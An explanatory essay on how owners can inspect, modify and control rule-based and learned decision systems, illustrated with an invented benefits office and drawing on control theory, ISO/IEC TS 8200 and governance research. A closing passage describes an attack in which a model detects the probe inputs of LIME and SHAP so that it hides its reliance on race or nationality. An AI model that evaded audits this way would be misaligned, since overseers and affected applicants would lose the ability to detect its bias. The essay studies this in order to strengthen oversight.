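# Control of white-box and black-box AI systems: which decisions an owner can influence

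## The system owner and two ways to build a system that decides

An AI system that decides, or helps an official decide, can follow either rules that people wrote down or a pattern that a training procedure fitted to past cases. Banks, employers, hospitals and public authorities use both kinds to choose who gets a loan, whose CV a recruiter reads or whose claim someone checks. Engineers call a system a white box when a competent person can read and follow how it reaches its decisions, and a black box when even experts cannot. The organisation responsible for the results can read, edit and sign off the rules of a white box, but with a black box it can mostly choose what goes in, test what comes out and limit how the output is used.

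Writers on the subject often don't say which kind of system they mean. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 widely cited papers on AI in government and could not tell with certainty what kind of system the researchers had studied in 50 of them. They found that 41% of the papers drew at least one conclusion that went further than the system studied could support.

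### Who answers for the system

The system owner is the organisation, or the person named within it, that answers for an AI system and decides on its development, use and retirement. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the University of Turku in Finland, describes this role as part of its hourglass model of AI governance. The model places laws, ethical principles and public pressure at the top and the organisation in the narrow middle, where it translates them into the 67 tasks at the bottom. Most of these tasks have a named role in charge. The model gives each AI system an owner, who needs enough knowledge of the system to weigh its risks against its rewards, and enough authority and resources to keep it in line with the organisation's values and risk tolerance.

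Management can give the system owner authority and a budget, but the owner has to learn about the system. The method used to build it limits how much the owner can learn.

The Turku group distinguishes the system owner from the algorithm owner, who is responsible for the component that does the computing. In a system that screens job applicants, the system owner decides what the screening is for, who uses it and whom it affects, while the algorithm owner manages the training data and performance metrics. The group says every system should have an owner, but an algorithm should have one only "to the extent possible", because organisations buy some of their algorithms from vendors and may get little access to them. In that case, Mäntymäki and colleagues advise the owner to review whatever documentation is available and judge whether using the algorithm would exceed the organisation's risk tolerance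 or break the law.

The vendor in such a case is the supplier, meaning whoever builds or hosts the model when that is not the system owner. The EU legal terms are "provider" for the supplier and "deployer" for the user organisation. The Turku model prescribes how organisations should govern AI. Its makers developed it with partner companies and tested it with a large Finnish financial firm. They list case studies of how organisations govern AI in practice among the work still to do.

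### One office, two systems

Suppose that a benefits office receives 10,000 applications a year. Its investigators have time to look closely at 1,000 of them, so the office needs some way to pick the 1,000. The office is the system owner, and it has named its head of claims as the person who answers for the system. (The office, the applicant and all the figures are invented.)

The office could build a rule-based system, one whose decision rules people wrote. Officials and lawyers sit down together and agree that an application goes to an investigator if any of these holds:

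1. The income that the applicant declares differs by more than 20% from the income in the tax register.
2. The applicant's bank account also appears on another open claim.
3. The applicant's work record shows a gap of more than six months in the past two years.

A programmer puts the three rules into code. On last year's applications they pick out about 1,000.

The office could instead build a learned model, in which a training procedure fits the way of deciding to data. The archive holds 8,000 past cases that investigators examined and marked as irregular or in order. Each case has 15 fields, such as declared income, registered income, rent, number of children, months at the present address and length of any gap in the work record. The office chooses a training procedure called a random forest, which grows 500 decision trees, each from a different random sample of the past cases. A decision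 tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is the rent above 700 euros? has the applicant moved in the past ten months?) that ends in a verdict. Nobody writes these questions by hand; at each branching, the procedure tries questions on a few of the fields and keeps the one that best separates the irregular cases from the others. A new application goes through all 500 trees, and its score is the share of trees that end in "irregular". Finally, the office sets a threshold, the score above which a model's output triggers an action. It chooses 0.60 because about 1,000 of last year's 10,000 applications scored higher.

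Now Mrs Holt applies. She declares an income of 1,400 euros a month, and the tax register has 1,500, a difference of just under 7%. Her bank account appears on no other claim. Her work record shows a seven-month gap, when she was on parental leave.

The first two written rules do not apply to her, but the third does, so her file goes to an investigator. The office can give the reason in one sentence. If she complains, the head of claims can look at the rule, see that it counts parental leave as a gap, and ask whether anyone meant it to.

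In the learned model, her 15 fields run through 500 trees, and 355 of them end in "irregular". Her score is 355/500, or 0.71, which is above 0.60, so her file goes to an investigator. The office can print out every step that led to this score. If an average tree holds 200 questions, the forest holds 100,000, and at about ten per tree her application passed through some 5,000 of them. Each question is easy to understand, but the office can't combine them into an explanation to put in a letter. The parental leave may have mattered a great deal or hardly at all, because in one tree the gap counts only when the rent is high, in another only when there are no children, and many trees don't use it at all. The score means that most of the trees, all fitted to other people's files, placed her among the irregular cases, which is not a finding about Mrs Holt herself.

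Her case is a reason not to trust written rules too much. Rystrøm and colleagues give a very similar example that involves no learning from data: a seemingly neutral rule that declines benefits after more than six months without work, and so may disadvantage women on maternity leave. The owner can read such a rule, but its effect on people depends on the lives they lead. Being able to read it helps once somebody notices the harm, because the owner can then look at the relevant line of code.

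The office could also have chosen a simpler training procedure that fitted one weight to each of the 15 fields. A clerk with a calculator could then have added up Mrs Holt's points and seen which fields put her over the threshold. A learned model simple enough to read in this way is called a transparent learned model. Whether a system's logic comes from people or from a training procedure is therefore separate from whether anyone can read it.

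### What the two words mean

People call a system a black box for three different reasons, which Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society, described in 2016 as forms of opacity. Someone may keep the system secret on purpose, the reader may lack the technical training to understand it, or the system may be too complex to follow because training optimises over a great many variables at once and people do not reason like that. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (June 2026) uses the same division and proposes a remedy for each form.

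The remedy only partly addresses complexity. Cofone acknowledges that even the engineers who built a deep learning model often cannot tell exactly why a given input led to a given output, but says they can still describe what data went in, how they tested the model and how often it errs. The forest has the same problem. Even with every number in it and a statistician's help, the head of claims would still face all 5,000 of Mrs Holt's questions.

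When a company keeps a system secret, someone should check whether its reason for withholding information is sound. Cofone's example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about the tool. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to hand over policies, training materials and documents on its internal AI review board, though not to publish its source code. By then, a Senate investigation had found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool went live. That figure came from the company's records, and finding it did not require understanding the model. The company responsible for the tool had access all along to information that patients could not see.

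A system can be opaque to people because they lack the skill to read it, in which case they need someone to interpret it for them. A statistician can read a table of 15 weights in a few minutes, but it means little to most applicants. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, give this form of opacity more weight than engineers usually do. They argue that what matters legally is whether the person entitled to an explanation can understand it, and that if that person cannot, the system is "functionally a black box" even if its developers can explain it to one another.

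That test is fair for Mrs Holt's rights but too strict for the owner's control, since an organisation that cannot read a table of weights can employ someone who can. It can also end secrecy by contract or, failing that, in court. If the model is still too complex to follow once the owner has both access and an expert, the only complete solution is to use a different model. The strict definitions therefore depend on complexity alone. A white-box system has decision logic that a competent person can read and follow, whether people wrote that logic or a procedure learned it. A black-box system has decision logic that even experts cannot read in a useful way. The word "useful" is necessary because experts can always read something. Reed and colleagues imagine an engineer who recovers a set of rules from an image classifier and finds that they test whether the pixel at some address is brighter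 than some value. The engineer can read each rule but learns nothing from it about why the picture is of a moose.

Using "black box" only to describe complexity also means that a supplier cannot use the term to excuse withholding its product's error rates. Whether to disclose them is a matter of the supplier's policy.

### Three hard cases

An open-weight language model is one whose maker publishes the weights, the numbers fitted during training, so that anyone can download and run it. Its owner has white-box access, which means permission to see the model's code and internal numbers. This is a high level of access among the several that auditors work with, but it does not by itself make the model understandable. Reading all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model at one per second would take about 2,200 years, and the reader would still not know why the model gave any of its answers. *Brokerage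 in the Black Box* (2026) attributes this opacity mainly to the mathematical complexity of large models, and treats secrecy and thin documentation as lesser causes. It adds that even when researchers find which features influenced an output, those features seldom match the categories in which people perceive and reason. The paper also calls the opacity enduring, but this is a forecast about research and is less certain than the paper's explanation of the causes.

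The open-weight model is therefore a black-box system that everyone can access. That access is still useful because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, open weights can let a public body process sensitive data that it could not process with a proprietary model.

The secret points score is the reverse case. Suppose a supplier sells the benefits office a score that adds up points for each of the 15 fields, with a referral above 40. The supplier calls the points a trade secret and delivers only the totals. The score is a white-box system, simple enough to fit on a sheet of paper, but the owner has no permission to read it. Until the owner gets that permission, it has to treat the score much as it would treat the forest, by feeding in applications and observing the results. Unlike the owner of the forest, this owner can remedy the problem with a clause in the next contract that gives it access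 to the points.

Suppliers defend such secrecy on two grounds, that competitors would copy the score and that applicants would game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, advise against taking either at face value. They regard the people who build and use decision systems as agents of the public who also have their own interests, and secrecy can hide a design that serves those interests. As Cofone analyses it, the gaming argument requires that applicants can easily change their result on a criterion without becoming any more deserving. In the benefits office, that might be true of a field that applicants fill in themselves and nobody checks, but hardly of the number of their children. Legitimate secrecy would then cover one or two fields rather than the whole sheet.

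A large rule base is harder to classify. A program that applies a country's whole benefits law may hold thousands of rules. People wrote every one of them, so the system is rule-based, but Rystrøm and colleagues accept that thousands of intersecting rules can exceed what a human mind can handle. Two thousand rules already make almost two million pairs that might interact. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand its workings but it has too many parts to get through, and opaque in principle when nobody, user or developer, is in a position to understand it. On this account, models trained on large datasets usually have both kinds, because the training procedure has settled part of the program without anyone overseeing it.

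The rule base is opaque only in practice, and how opaque it is depends on the question. If Mrs Holt wants to know why the program turned her down, the owner can look in a log for the handful of rules that applied to her. But if the minister wants to know how a change to rule 1,412 would affect all applicants, nobody can answer with confidence before running the change on real files. The same program therefore seems to be a white box for a single decision and close to a black box as a whole. Readability comes in degrees, and an owner who inherits a program of this size should not assume that it is still readable just because people wrote it.

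Reed and colleagues count any AI that works through if-then statements as rule-based, and they expect all but the simplest of these systems to get their rules from machine learning. Such a program can look just like the benefits law on screen, but it is a learned model, and there is no official to ask what a given rule was for.

### Five types, and what the owner loses at each step

"White-box" and "black-box" mark the ends of a range. Rystrøm and colleagues divide this range into five types, separating them only where a technical difference changes what people can do with the system, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect the logic. Differences that only make predictions more accurate do not count. The table adds what each type would look like in the benefits office and what the owner gives up by moving to it.

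| Type | What sets it apart | In the benefits office | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the decision rules in code | The three rules | Officials' discretion in the single case |
| Glass-box | A procedure learns the rules from data, and experts can still read them | A points score fitted to the 15 fields | Authorship of the rules |
| Black-box | The learned logic resists reading, even by experts | The forest of 500 trees | A readable reason for each decision |
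| General-purpose | Broad training comes first, usually at a supplier, and adaptation to the task later | A language model that reads the application and recommends what to do | Command of the training data, the training and the design |
| Agentic | The system pursues a goal through a series of actions | A language model that requests documents, compares registers and opens cases | A single output to check before anything happens |

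Even hand-coded systems, the rule-based systems in the example, take away officials' discretion. An official who knew what parental leave looks like in the register would have approved Mrs Holt's case, but no longer can. American states run large benefits programs of this type, including Florida's ACCESS and California's CalWIN. According to the legal scholarship that Rystrøm and colleagues draw on, when these programs failed, the usual cause was a rule that had been coded wrongly or that distorted the policy behind it. Scholars disagree about whether such programs count as AI, but the answer doesn't affect what their owners can read or edit.

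The glass-box type is the transparent learned model. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It is a logistic regression, a formula with one fitted weight per variable, so auditors can look up which variables raise a family's score. The weights come from historical child welfare records rather than from officials' choices, and learned rules of this kind can carry over old inequalities in the data. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the easiest way for a simple model to reach decent overall accuracy is often to fit the majority and neglect small groups and odd cases. They call the trade-off between flexibility and readability a technical inevitability, and see it as one reason administrators move to black boxes. That is a strong claim, because with only 15 fields the gain from a forest may be large or close to nothing,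 and the office would have to build both models and compare them to find out.

Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool illustrates what goes missing at the third step. The company trained it on ten years of CVs, and it came to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. The bias arose from a combination of many weak signals, so there was no rule about women to delete, and people could find the bias only in the results. Amazon still had considerable control, as owners of black-box systems of this type usually do. It handled the data and training in-house, and it was able to abandon the tool when it chose to.

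A general-purpose system's logic is no more readable than that of other black boxes, and the supplier, rather than the owner, also chooses the training data and the design. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that owners may leave evaluation, the measuring of a system's behaviour on chosen inputs, to the supplier too, because the supplier's published test results are so convenient. New York City built a chatbot called MyCity on external models to guide business owners through local regulations, but didn't test it enough on that subject, and it wrongly advised that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A subtler risk is that a language model can fluently explain its own recommendation, with no guarantee that the explanation matches whatever produced the recommendation.

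An agentic system changes when an owner can step in. The head of claims can look at a score before anyone acts on it, but an agentic system may have written to an employer, matched two registers and opened a case before there is a result to review. Someone therefore has to oversee the system while it runs and be able to interrupt it. Public examples are still few. Estonia is rebuilding Bürokratt, once a hand-coded chatbot, around a language model that fetches information from the state's databases by itself. It hopes Bürokratt will one day coordinate the AI agents of different agencies.

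The ladder is a simplification, especially at the top. In the typology, general-purpose systems are a subset of black-box systems, and agentic systems are a subset of general-purpose ones. Yet Rystrøm and colleagues also list autonomous vehicles as agentic, and these need not all use a general-purpose model. Even a simple rule-based program can stop a payment overnight without supervision. The owner therefore has to decide separately how far a system acts on its own and how far people can read it.

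### The powers and the decision levels

An owner's control over any of the five types comes down to three powers:

- **Inspect**: to read why the system decides as it does.
- **Modify**: to change that.
- **Approve**: to authorise the system's use.

The owner exercises them at decision points, moments at which someone can choose between options that change how the system behaves or what its output does. Setting the threshold at 0.60 was one. The stage at which a decision point lies is its decision level. The Turku group sorts its tasks into planning and design, building and interpretation, verification and validation, and operation and monitoring. A slightly finer division suits the question of control, because it keeps the choice of purpose apart from the choice of model and gives the end of a system's life a place of its own:

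- **Purpose**: whether the office should select cases by machine at all, and what it wants to find.
- **Type of model**: written rules, a points score, a forest or a supplier's language model.
- **Data and training**: which past cases and which of the 15 fields go in.
- **Release**: whether this version may handle real applications.
- **Operation**: where the threshold stands, and who looks at a referral before it takes effect.
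- **Change or withdrawal**: when to alter the system, replace it or switch it off.

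## What it means to control a system

An owner may have the powers to inspect, modify and approve a system, but using them may change little. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, has a precise test for whether anyone can steer a system at all. The Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kalman set it out in 1960.

### Steering a system and seeing its state

Kalman wrote in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* that to control a machine, an engineer must be able to change some quantities, the inputs, and measure others, the outputs. In a car, the accelerator is an input and the speedometer reading is an output. Inputs affect outputs through the machine's state, which is the smallest set of numbers someone needs to know now to predict what the machine will do under any later inputs.

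A system is controllable if some control action can take it from any starting state to any desired state in a finite time, according to the one-sentence version of Kalman's definition quoted in Gilbert (1963). A system is observable if someone who watches its outputs for a finite time can work out its state.

Suppose that a person has two debts, x₁ and x₂, which grow continuously at 100% and 200% a year. A single stream of payments, u, may act on one or both of them (a negative u is a repayment, a positive u is new borrowing):

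- dx₁/dt = x₁ + b₁u
- dx₂/dt = 2x₂ + b₂u

Engineers write this as dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where A = diag(1, 2) contains the growth rates and B = (b₁, b₂) gives how strongly a payment acts on each debt. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) gives a test for whether a system of this form is controllable. The test uses a matrix with columns B, AB, A²B and so on, one for each state variable. The system is controllable exactly when no column is a linear combination of the others, which means that the rank of the matrix equals the number of state variables. With two debts, the matrix is [B, AB] and its rank must be 2.

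If payments reach only the first debt, B = (1, 0). Then AB = (1 × 1, 2 × 0) = (1, 0), the same as B, so the rank is 1. The second debt follows dx₂/dt = 2x₂ and keeps growing whatever the debtor pays.

If every euro comes off both debts, B = (1, 1) and AB = (1, 2). The matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its determinant is 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1, which is not zero. The rank is therefore 2, and one stream of payments can bring both debts to any level. One stream is enough because the debts grow at different speeds. Paying early rather than late makes more difference to the faster-growing debt, so the debtor can ​change one debt relative to the other by timing the payments. If both debts grew at 100%, AB would equal B and the rank would fall to 1. The debtor could then set the total of the two debts but not the difference between them.

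Observability works similarly. Suppose the lender's statement shows only the total debt, which is 5,000 euros and, without payments, is growing at 8,000 euros a year. The total is x₁ + x₂ and its rate of growth is x₁ + 2x₂, so x₂ must be 3,000 and x₁ must be 2,000. If the statements show only the first debt, the debtor can never work out the second from them. The debtor might still be able to control both debts, but would not know how much to pay.

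### What carries over to AI systems

An owner can have a control that works perfectly and still has no effect on what matters. The debtor with B = (1, 0), for example, has a working control that cannot affect the larger problem.

The test itself is much harder to carry over, because nobody can compute AB without knowing A and B. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) take from control theory the idea that controllability depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. They think it is impossible to design controls that limit a system's failures if the context changes or nothing bounds what the system may do.

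The benefits office has every number in its forest, but it has no compact description, like A and B, that would let it predict the effect of a change before making it. An office that rents a model from a supplier has neither the numbers nor such a description.

The owner cannot always recover such a description by feeding in inputs and recording outputs, even for a simple linear system. Kalman proved in 1963 that such experiments identify only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable. If payments reach only the first debt and the statement shows only the first debt, every experiment will be consistent with there being just one debt, even while the second doubles about every four months. Because the proof is for linear systems, it applies to a forest or a language model only by analogy. Tests of a learned model have a similar limit, because they can reveal only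 behaviour that the test cases provoke and that somebody measures.

Written rules give their owner more control, but the advantage is smaller than it may seem. The office knows its three rules completely, but it wants to control the flow of irregular claims, which also depends on applicants. If applicants learn that a 20% difference in income triggers an investigation, some will declare 19% less than they earn.

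### Controllability as a design requirement

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) defines controllability as the property that lets a controller, who may be an authorised person or another external agent, intervene in the functioning of an AI system. To be controllable, the system must be able to present its states to the controller and to accept and carry out instructions that move it from one state to another.

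A state here is a stage of operation, such as scoring, paused or retraining. It should be meaningful to the business, last long enough to be tested, appear in logs or similar records, and be reachable through defined commands. Meeting these criteria doesn't require anyone to understand why the model gave an application a score of 0.71. ISO/IEC recommends controllability especially for techniques that cannot offer full explanations or verifiable behaviour. But it acknowledges that a list of states may stay incomplete for deep learning, because nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance.

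The specification also uses a narrow notion of safety. In one of its examples, a credit system blocks a loan because it has wrongly predicted the risk of default. The system has failed to operate as specified, but it hasn't necessarily entered an unsafe state. By the same reasoning, a program that sends Mrs Holt to an investigator for no good reason could be fully controllable, as long as someone can see that it is running and can stop it.

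Stopping an AI system has drawbacks. TS 8200 describes a transfer of control as one controller releasing a set of control points (the switches, functions or signals through which instructions enter) and another taking them over. The transfer takes time and other resources, and either side may be uncertain about the other's condition. Control can also have irreversible side effects.

Suppose the office pauses the forest and has officials pick files by hand. Its 10,000 applications a year come to about 192 a week. At ten minutes each, they take 32 hours a week, nearly a full-time job. If the office can't spare someone for this work, it can't pause the forest for long.

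For this reason, ISO/IEC calls for verifying and validating the controls themselves, including by reviewing how they performed. The office could press the button when work is quiet, check that no referrals are sent, and measure how long the officials need to take over.

This is control in the engineer's sense. According to the specification, ISO/IEC's guidance on AI risk management uses the word differently, to mean an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities it has identified as sources of risk. A system owner also needs this second kind of control, which a pause button alone does not provide.

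### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood try to distinguish control from oversight by when a measure applies and at what level. Control applies before or during operation, through technical means or working arrangements. Oversight is either part of policy and governance or happens after the fact. They take this distinction partly from research on company boards, where control includes the ability to start, limit or end an action, and oversight means watching over what others do.

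In the benefits office, a limit in the code that stops the forest from referring more than 25 files a day would be control. An appeal by Mrs Holt, a report on near misses and a yearly review by the ministry would be oversight. Oversight can repair damage or give managers a reason to be careful, but it can prevent a failure only by working through some control.

Control and oversight have different weak points. Control needs either predefined limits or a person who can judge on the spot, and it fails if harm arrives faster than the reaction. Oversight depends on detecting failures. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a crude measure of supervision. Suppose an office audits 30% of last year's referrals, recognises 60% of the mistaken ones among them, and corrects 90% of those. Then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.162, so the office corrects only about 16% of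 all mistaken referrals, even though each of the three figures might look respectable on its own.

Whether a check counts as control or oversight depends on where one draws the edge of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a quality inspector at the end. The inspection is a control if the system includes the inspector, and oversight if the system is only the machinery. The same question arises when an investigator reads a file before the office stops a payment. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management, provided it states clearly how the supervision works and what it is for.

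Supervision can fail when the way a system is used changes, even if the system itself does not. A self-driving car may rely on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain, which fails when the car carries only children. An office makes the same kind of change when it starts using its fraud score to decide whose payment to delay, even if the model stays the same.

### Control as reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a July 2026 preprint by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, argues that engineering definitions of control are too narrow, because a schoolteacher or a government can be in control without any physical lever. It defines control more broadly as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, no one controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and a lottery player who doesn't cheat lacks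 control because winning depends on luck.

They give four conditions for being in control.

1. **Setting and resetting goals.** The office must be able to decide that it wants to find irregular claims, and to change its mind if that turns out to be the wrong aim.
2. **A working control loop.** Someone or something has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, again and again. Following a theorem by the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby, Chin and colleagues add that whoever decides needs a good model of the surroundings, including how they will respond later on.
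3. **Requisite variety.** The range of possible responses must match the range of disturbances. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard fails this condition, and so does a thermostat that takes the temperature once a year.
4. **Goal alignment.** The parts of the system must not work against the whole. If the office paid its investigators for each irregularity they found, they would have a reason to find some in honest files.

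Requisite variety is the least familiar of these and perhaps the most useful to an owner. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice, and only what it will do counts toward its variety. The benefits office could technically change its threshold every morning, but if its procedures allow only one change a year, it has the same variety as an office that can make only one decision a year. A sudden wave of false claims in March would then continue until the next review.

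On this account, an owner can also be in control of some goals and not others, and need not direct every component. A delivery company, for example, controls when its parcels arrive without steering the trucks. This helps the owner of a black box, who may reach a goal by managing what surrounds the model. But Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as achieving it reliably, so an organisation could declare itself in control by setting a low standard. People outside the organisation, such as Mrs Holt, may want a say in the goals.

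### Where the definitions disagree

Testing before release best shows how the definitions differ. Manheim and Homewood classify red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and audits before deployment as oversight. This fits poorly with their own rule about timing, because such tests happen beforehand and are often technical. The deciding factor seems to be that a test changes nothing by itself. TS 8200 takes its definition of control from engineering, where control means monitoring output, comparing it with what was expected and correcting any difference. Under that definition, a test would be the first part of control, incomplete without the correction. Chin and colleagues' definition would count it as sensing, which is one step in a control loop.

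The three accounts differ less than they appear to, because all of them imply that an office gains knowledge but does not exercise control if it learns from a test that parents get higher scores and then releases the model unchanged. The test provides evidence for a decision, but someone must still be able to make that decision and carry it out.

The two meanings conflict more seriously when a system responds to commands but produces wrong results. A random forest that stops on command meets both conditions in TS 8200. But if it keeps referring honest people to investigators, the office is failing to reach its goal, and Chin and colleagues would say that the office lacks control in that respect. This broader meaning fits the owner's position better, because the owner is responsible for the system's results as well as for being able to pause it, though the narrower meaning is easier to check.

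### A four-part test of influence

None of these definitions tells an owner directly which decisions it can influence, but together they supply what such a test needs. An owner influences a decision point if it has all four of the following:

- **Authority**: it may make the decision, under the law, its contracts and its own rules.
- **A means of acting**: it has a lever that reaches the thing it wants to change.
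- **A prediction**: it can say beforehand, at least roughly, what the change will do.
- **A way to see the result**: it can find out afterwards whether the change did that.

The second and fourth are everyday versions of Kalman's two properties, and the third corresponds to the known model that his rank test requires. Authority has no counterpart in his equations, since he assumes that the engineer is allowed to use the controls. An owner who lacks only the third can still act, but doing so means experimenting on applicants. All four come in degrees, and whether an owner controls a system can depend on the goal.

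The head of claims wants the third of the written rules to stop counting gaps due to parental leave. The office has the authority to make this change because it wrote the rule and no statute prescribes it. A programmer can add the exception in an afternoon, provided that the work record gives the reason for a gap. To predict the effect, the office runs last year's applications through the amended rules and finds, say, that 140 of the 1,000 referrals drop out. It can also tell from the text of the rules alone that Mrs Holt's referral would be one of them.

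Seeing the result takes more effort. The office will notice that referrals have fallen, but it won't learn whether any of the 140 were irregular if it investigates only the files that the rules select. It could use some of the time it has saved to investigate a random sample of the files that no rule selected. With that sample, the decision passes on all four counts. The office would have the same problem with the forest, and a random sample would help there too.

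Now suppose the office uses the forest and considers raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.72. If the aim is to cut the investigators' workload, the change passes easily. The office is allowed to set the threshold and can change it in a minute. Based on last year's scores, it can expect about 560 referrals instead of 1,000, and anyone can count the files that arrive.

If the aim is to spare people who took parental leave, the same change fails on the second count. Mrs Holt, at 0.71, would avoid investigation, but so would about 440 others, many of whom never took leave, while a parent with a score of 0.75 would still be investigated. Like the debtor whose two debts grow at the same rate, the office can set the total number of people investigated, but not how that total divides between those who took leave and those who didn't. It could instead train a new forest without the field for gaps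 in the work record. This would address the problem more directly, but the number of children and the other remaining fields might carry much of the same information, and the office could not tell how much until it had trained and tested the new forest.

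## Inspecting how the system reaches its decisions

An owner can trace a decision back to the written rule that produced it. The owner can also check the rules against one another before anyone submits an application.

### Tracing and checking the three rules

The program's log would show that Mrs Holt did not meet the conditions of rules 1 and 2 but met the condition of rule 3 because of her seven-month gap. Engineers say that rule 3 "fired". The log gives the complete reason for the referral, because the program used nothing else to decide.

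An owner can check the rules without an applicant. An application either meets or fails each of the three conditions, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each combination has exactly one outcome. The file goes to an investigator in the seven where at least one condition is met, but not in the eighth, where none is.

Suppose an official adds a fourth rule that nobody on parental leave is referred to an investigator. In seven of the 16 combinations, the rules now require the office both to refer the file and not to refer it. A short program can list all seven conflicts. The office then has to decide which rule takes priority, and it might not want to exempt a parent whose bank account also appears on somebody else's claim.

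The office can use the same kind of check to find gaps in the rules on paper, before they affect any applicant. Rule 1 compares the declared income with the tax register, but someone who has just moved to the country has no entry there. If the programmer treats a missing entry as zero, any earnings will differ from it by more than 20%, and the program will refer every newcomer who has a job.

### When there are too many rules to read

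With 15 yes/no conditions instead of three, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations, which would take an official 546 hours, or about 14 working weeks, to check at one minute each. With 30 conditions, there are more than a billion. A computer can check the 32,768 combinations in less than a second and report every contradiction, but a person still has to judge whether each outcome is the one lawmakers intended.

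Tracing a single decision still works at this size, but explaining the system in advance is much harder. Reed and colleagues point out that there may be millions of paths through the rules and that a small change in the input can change the result greatly. A regulator would like one explanation that covers every path, but Reed and colleagues doubt that one always exists.

XCON is the classic example of a rule base that became too large and changed too often for people to keep up with by reading it. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, began using it in 1980 to work out which parts and cables each customer's order required. Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily,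 but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

The order in which rules fire adds to the difficulty. Many expert systems work in cycles, each time finding every rule whose conditions hold, picking one by priority, and carrying it out. This may change the facts, so different rules apply in the next cycle. Someone who reads a single rule can therefore see what it does but not when, or whether, the program will use it.

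Rules can also leave out the assumptions behind them. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that the expert systems of their day mostly held ready-made tactics rather than first principles, and that their explicit rules often did not state the limits of the knowledge in them. For example, whoever wrote the office's third rule was probably thinking of undeclared work, but the text does not restrict the rule to that.

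Someone reading a system's rules also has to know what the rules are supposed to achieve. In the US state benefits programs, the usual failure was code that did not match the policy. The legal scholar Danielle Citron wrote about these programs in 2008. Rystrøm and colleagues, who draw on her work, add that caseworkers often reviewed a sample of the results before the decisions became final.

A sample can easily miss an error of this kind. If a wrongly coded rule affects one application in 500, a caseworker who checks 100 results at random has an 82% chance of seeing none of the affected ones (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). A lawyer who can read code, or has a programmer's help, could find the mistake in a minute by comparing the rule with the statute. The benefit of readable rules depends on somebody making that comparison.

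### Explaining a black box after the fact

The office could print the 5,000 questions that the random forest used to score Mrs Holt, but it could not summarise them. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain a decision after the model has made it. Some mark the parts of an image or text that most affected the decision, some change the input slightly and measure how the output changes, and some approximate the complicated model with a simpler one.

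LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", changes the input and fits a simpler model to the results. It needs no view of the forest's insides, only the ability to send in applications and get scores back. For Mrs Holt it would work as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of her application.
2. Run each copy through the forest and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles her real application.
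4. Find the simple formula, with one number per field, that best reproduces the scores, counting the heavily weighted copies most.

In this example, only two of her fields vary, the gap in her work record and her rent, and each change halves a copy's weight. The forest's scores for the altered copies are invented.

| Copy | Forest's score | Weight | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, high rent (her real application) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.67 |
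| Gap, low rent | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| No gap, high rent | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| No gap, low rent | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The formula that fits best is 0.19 + 0.24 for the gap + 0.24 for the high rent. In the forest, however, neither the gap nor the high rent adds anything without the other, and together they add 0.36. Based on the formula, the office might write to Mrs Holt that her gap and her rent each added 0.24 to her score. The formula correctly predicts that she would have stayed below the threshold of 0.60 without the gap, but an official who took it for a general rule would wrongly believe that a gap raises the score of people with low rents.

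The numbers also depend on how the analyst weights the copies. If all four counted equally, the gap and the rent would each get 0.18 instead of 0.24. SHAP, another common method, adds the fields one at a time in every possible order and averages each field's contribution. Starting from the copy with no gap and a low rent, it also gives 0.18 to each. Added to that copy's score, these contributions equal her score exactly (0.35 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.71), but they don't show that the gap matters only when the rent is high.

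Someone who wants to hide what a model does can exploit these methods. With 15 fields, many of the altered copies describe unlikely households, such as one that pays 2,000 euros in rent from an income of 300. A supplier could train a model to detect such files and ignore nationality in them, while scoring real applicants by it. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on LIME and SHAP in 2020. Their model classified real defendants by race, but the explanations often named an irrelevant field instead.

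It is less clear how easily people believe a bad explanation. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that people may take a language model's fluent explanation of its own recommendation as authoritative. Reed and colleagues consider it a myth that people automatically trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, but the research they cite dates from 1999, before computers could write persuasive reasons.

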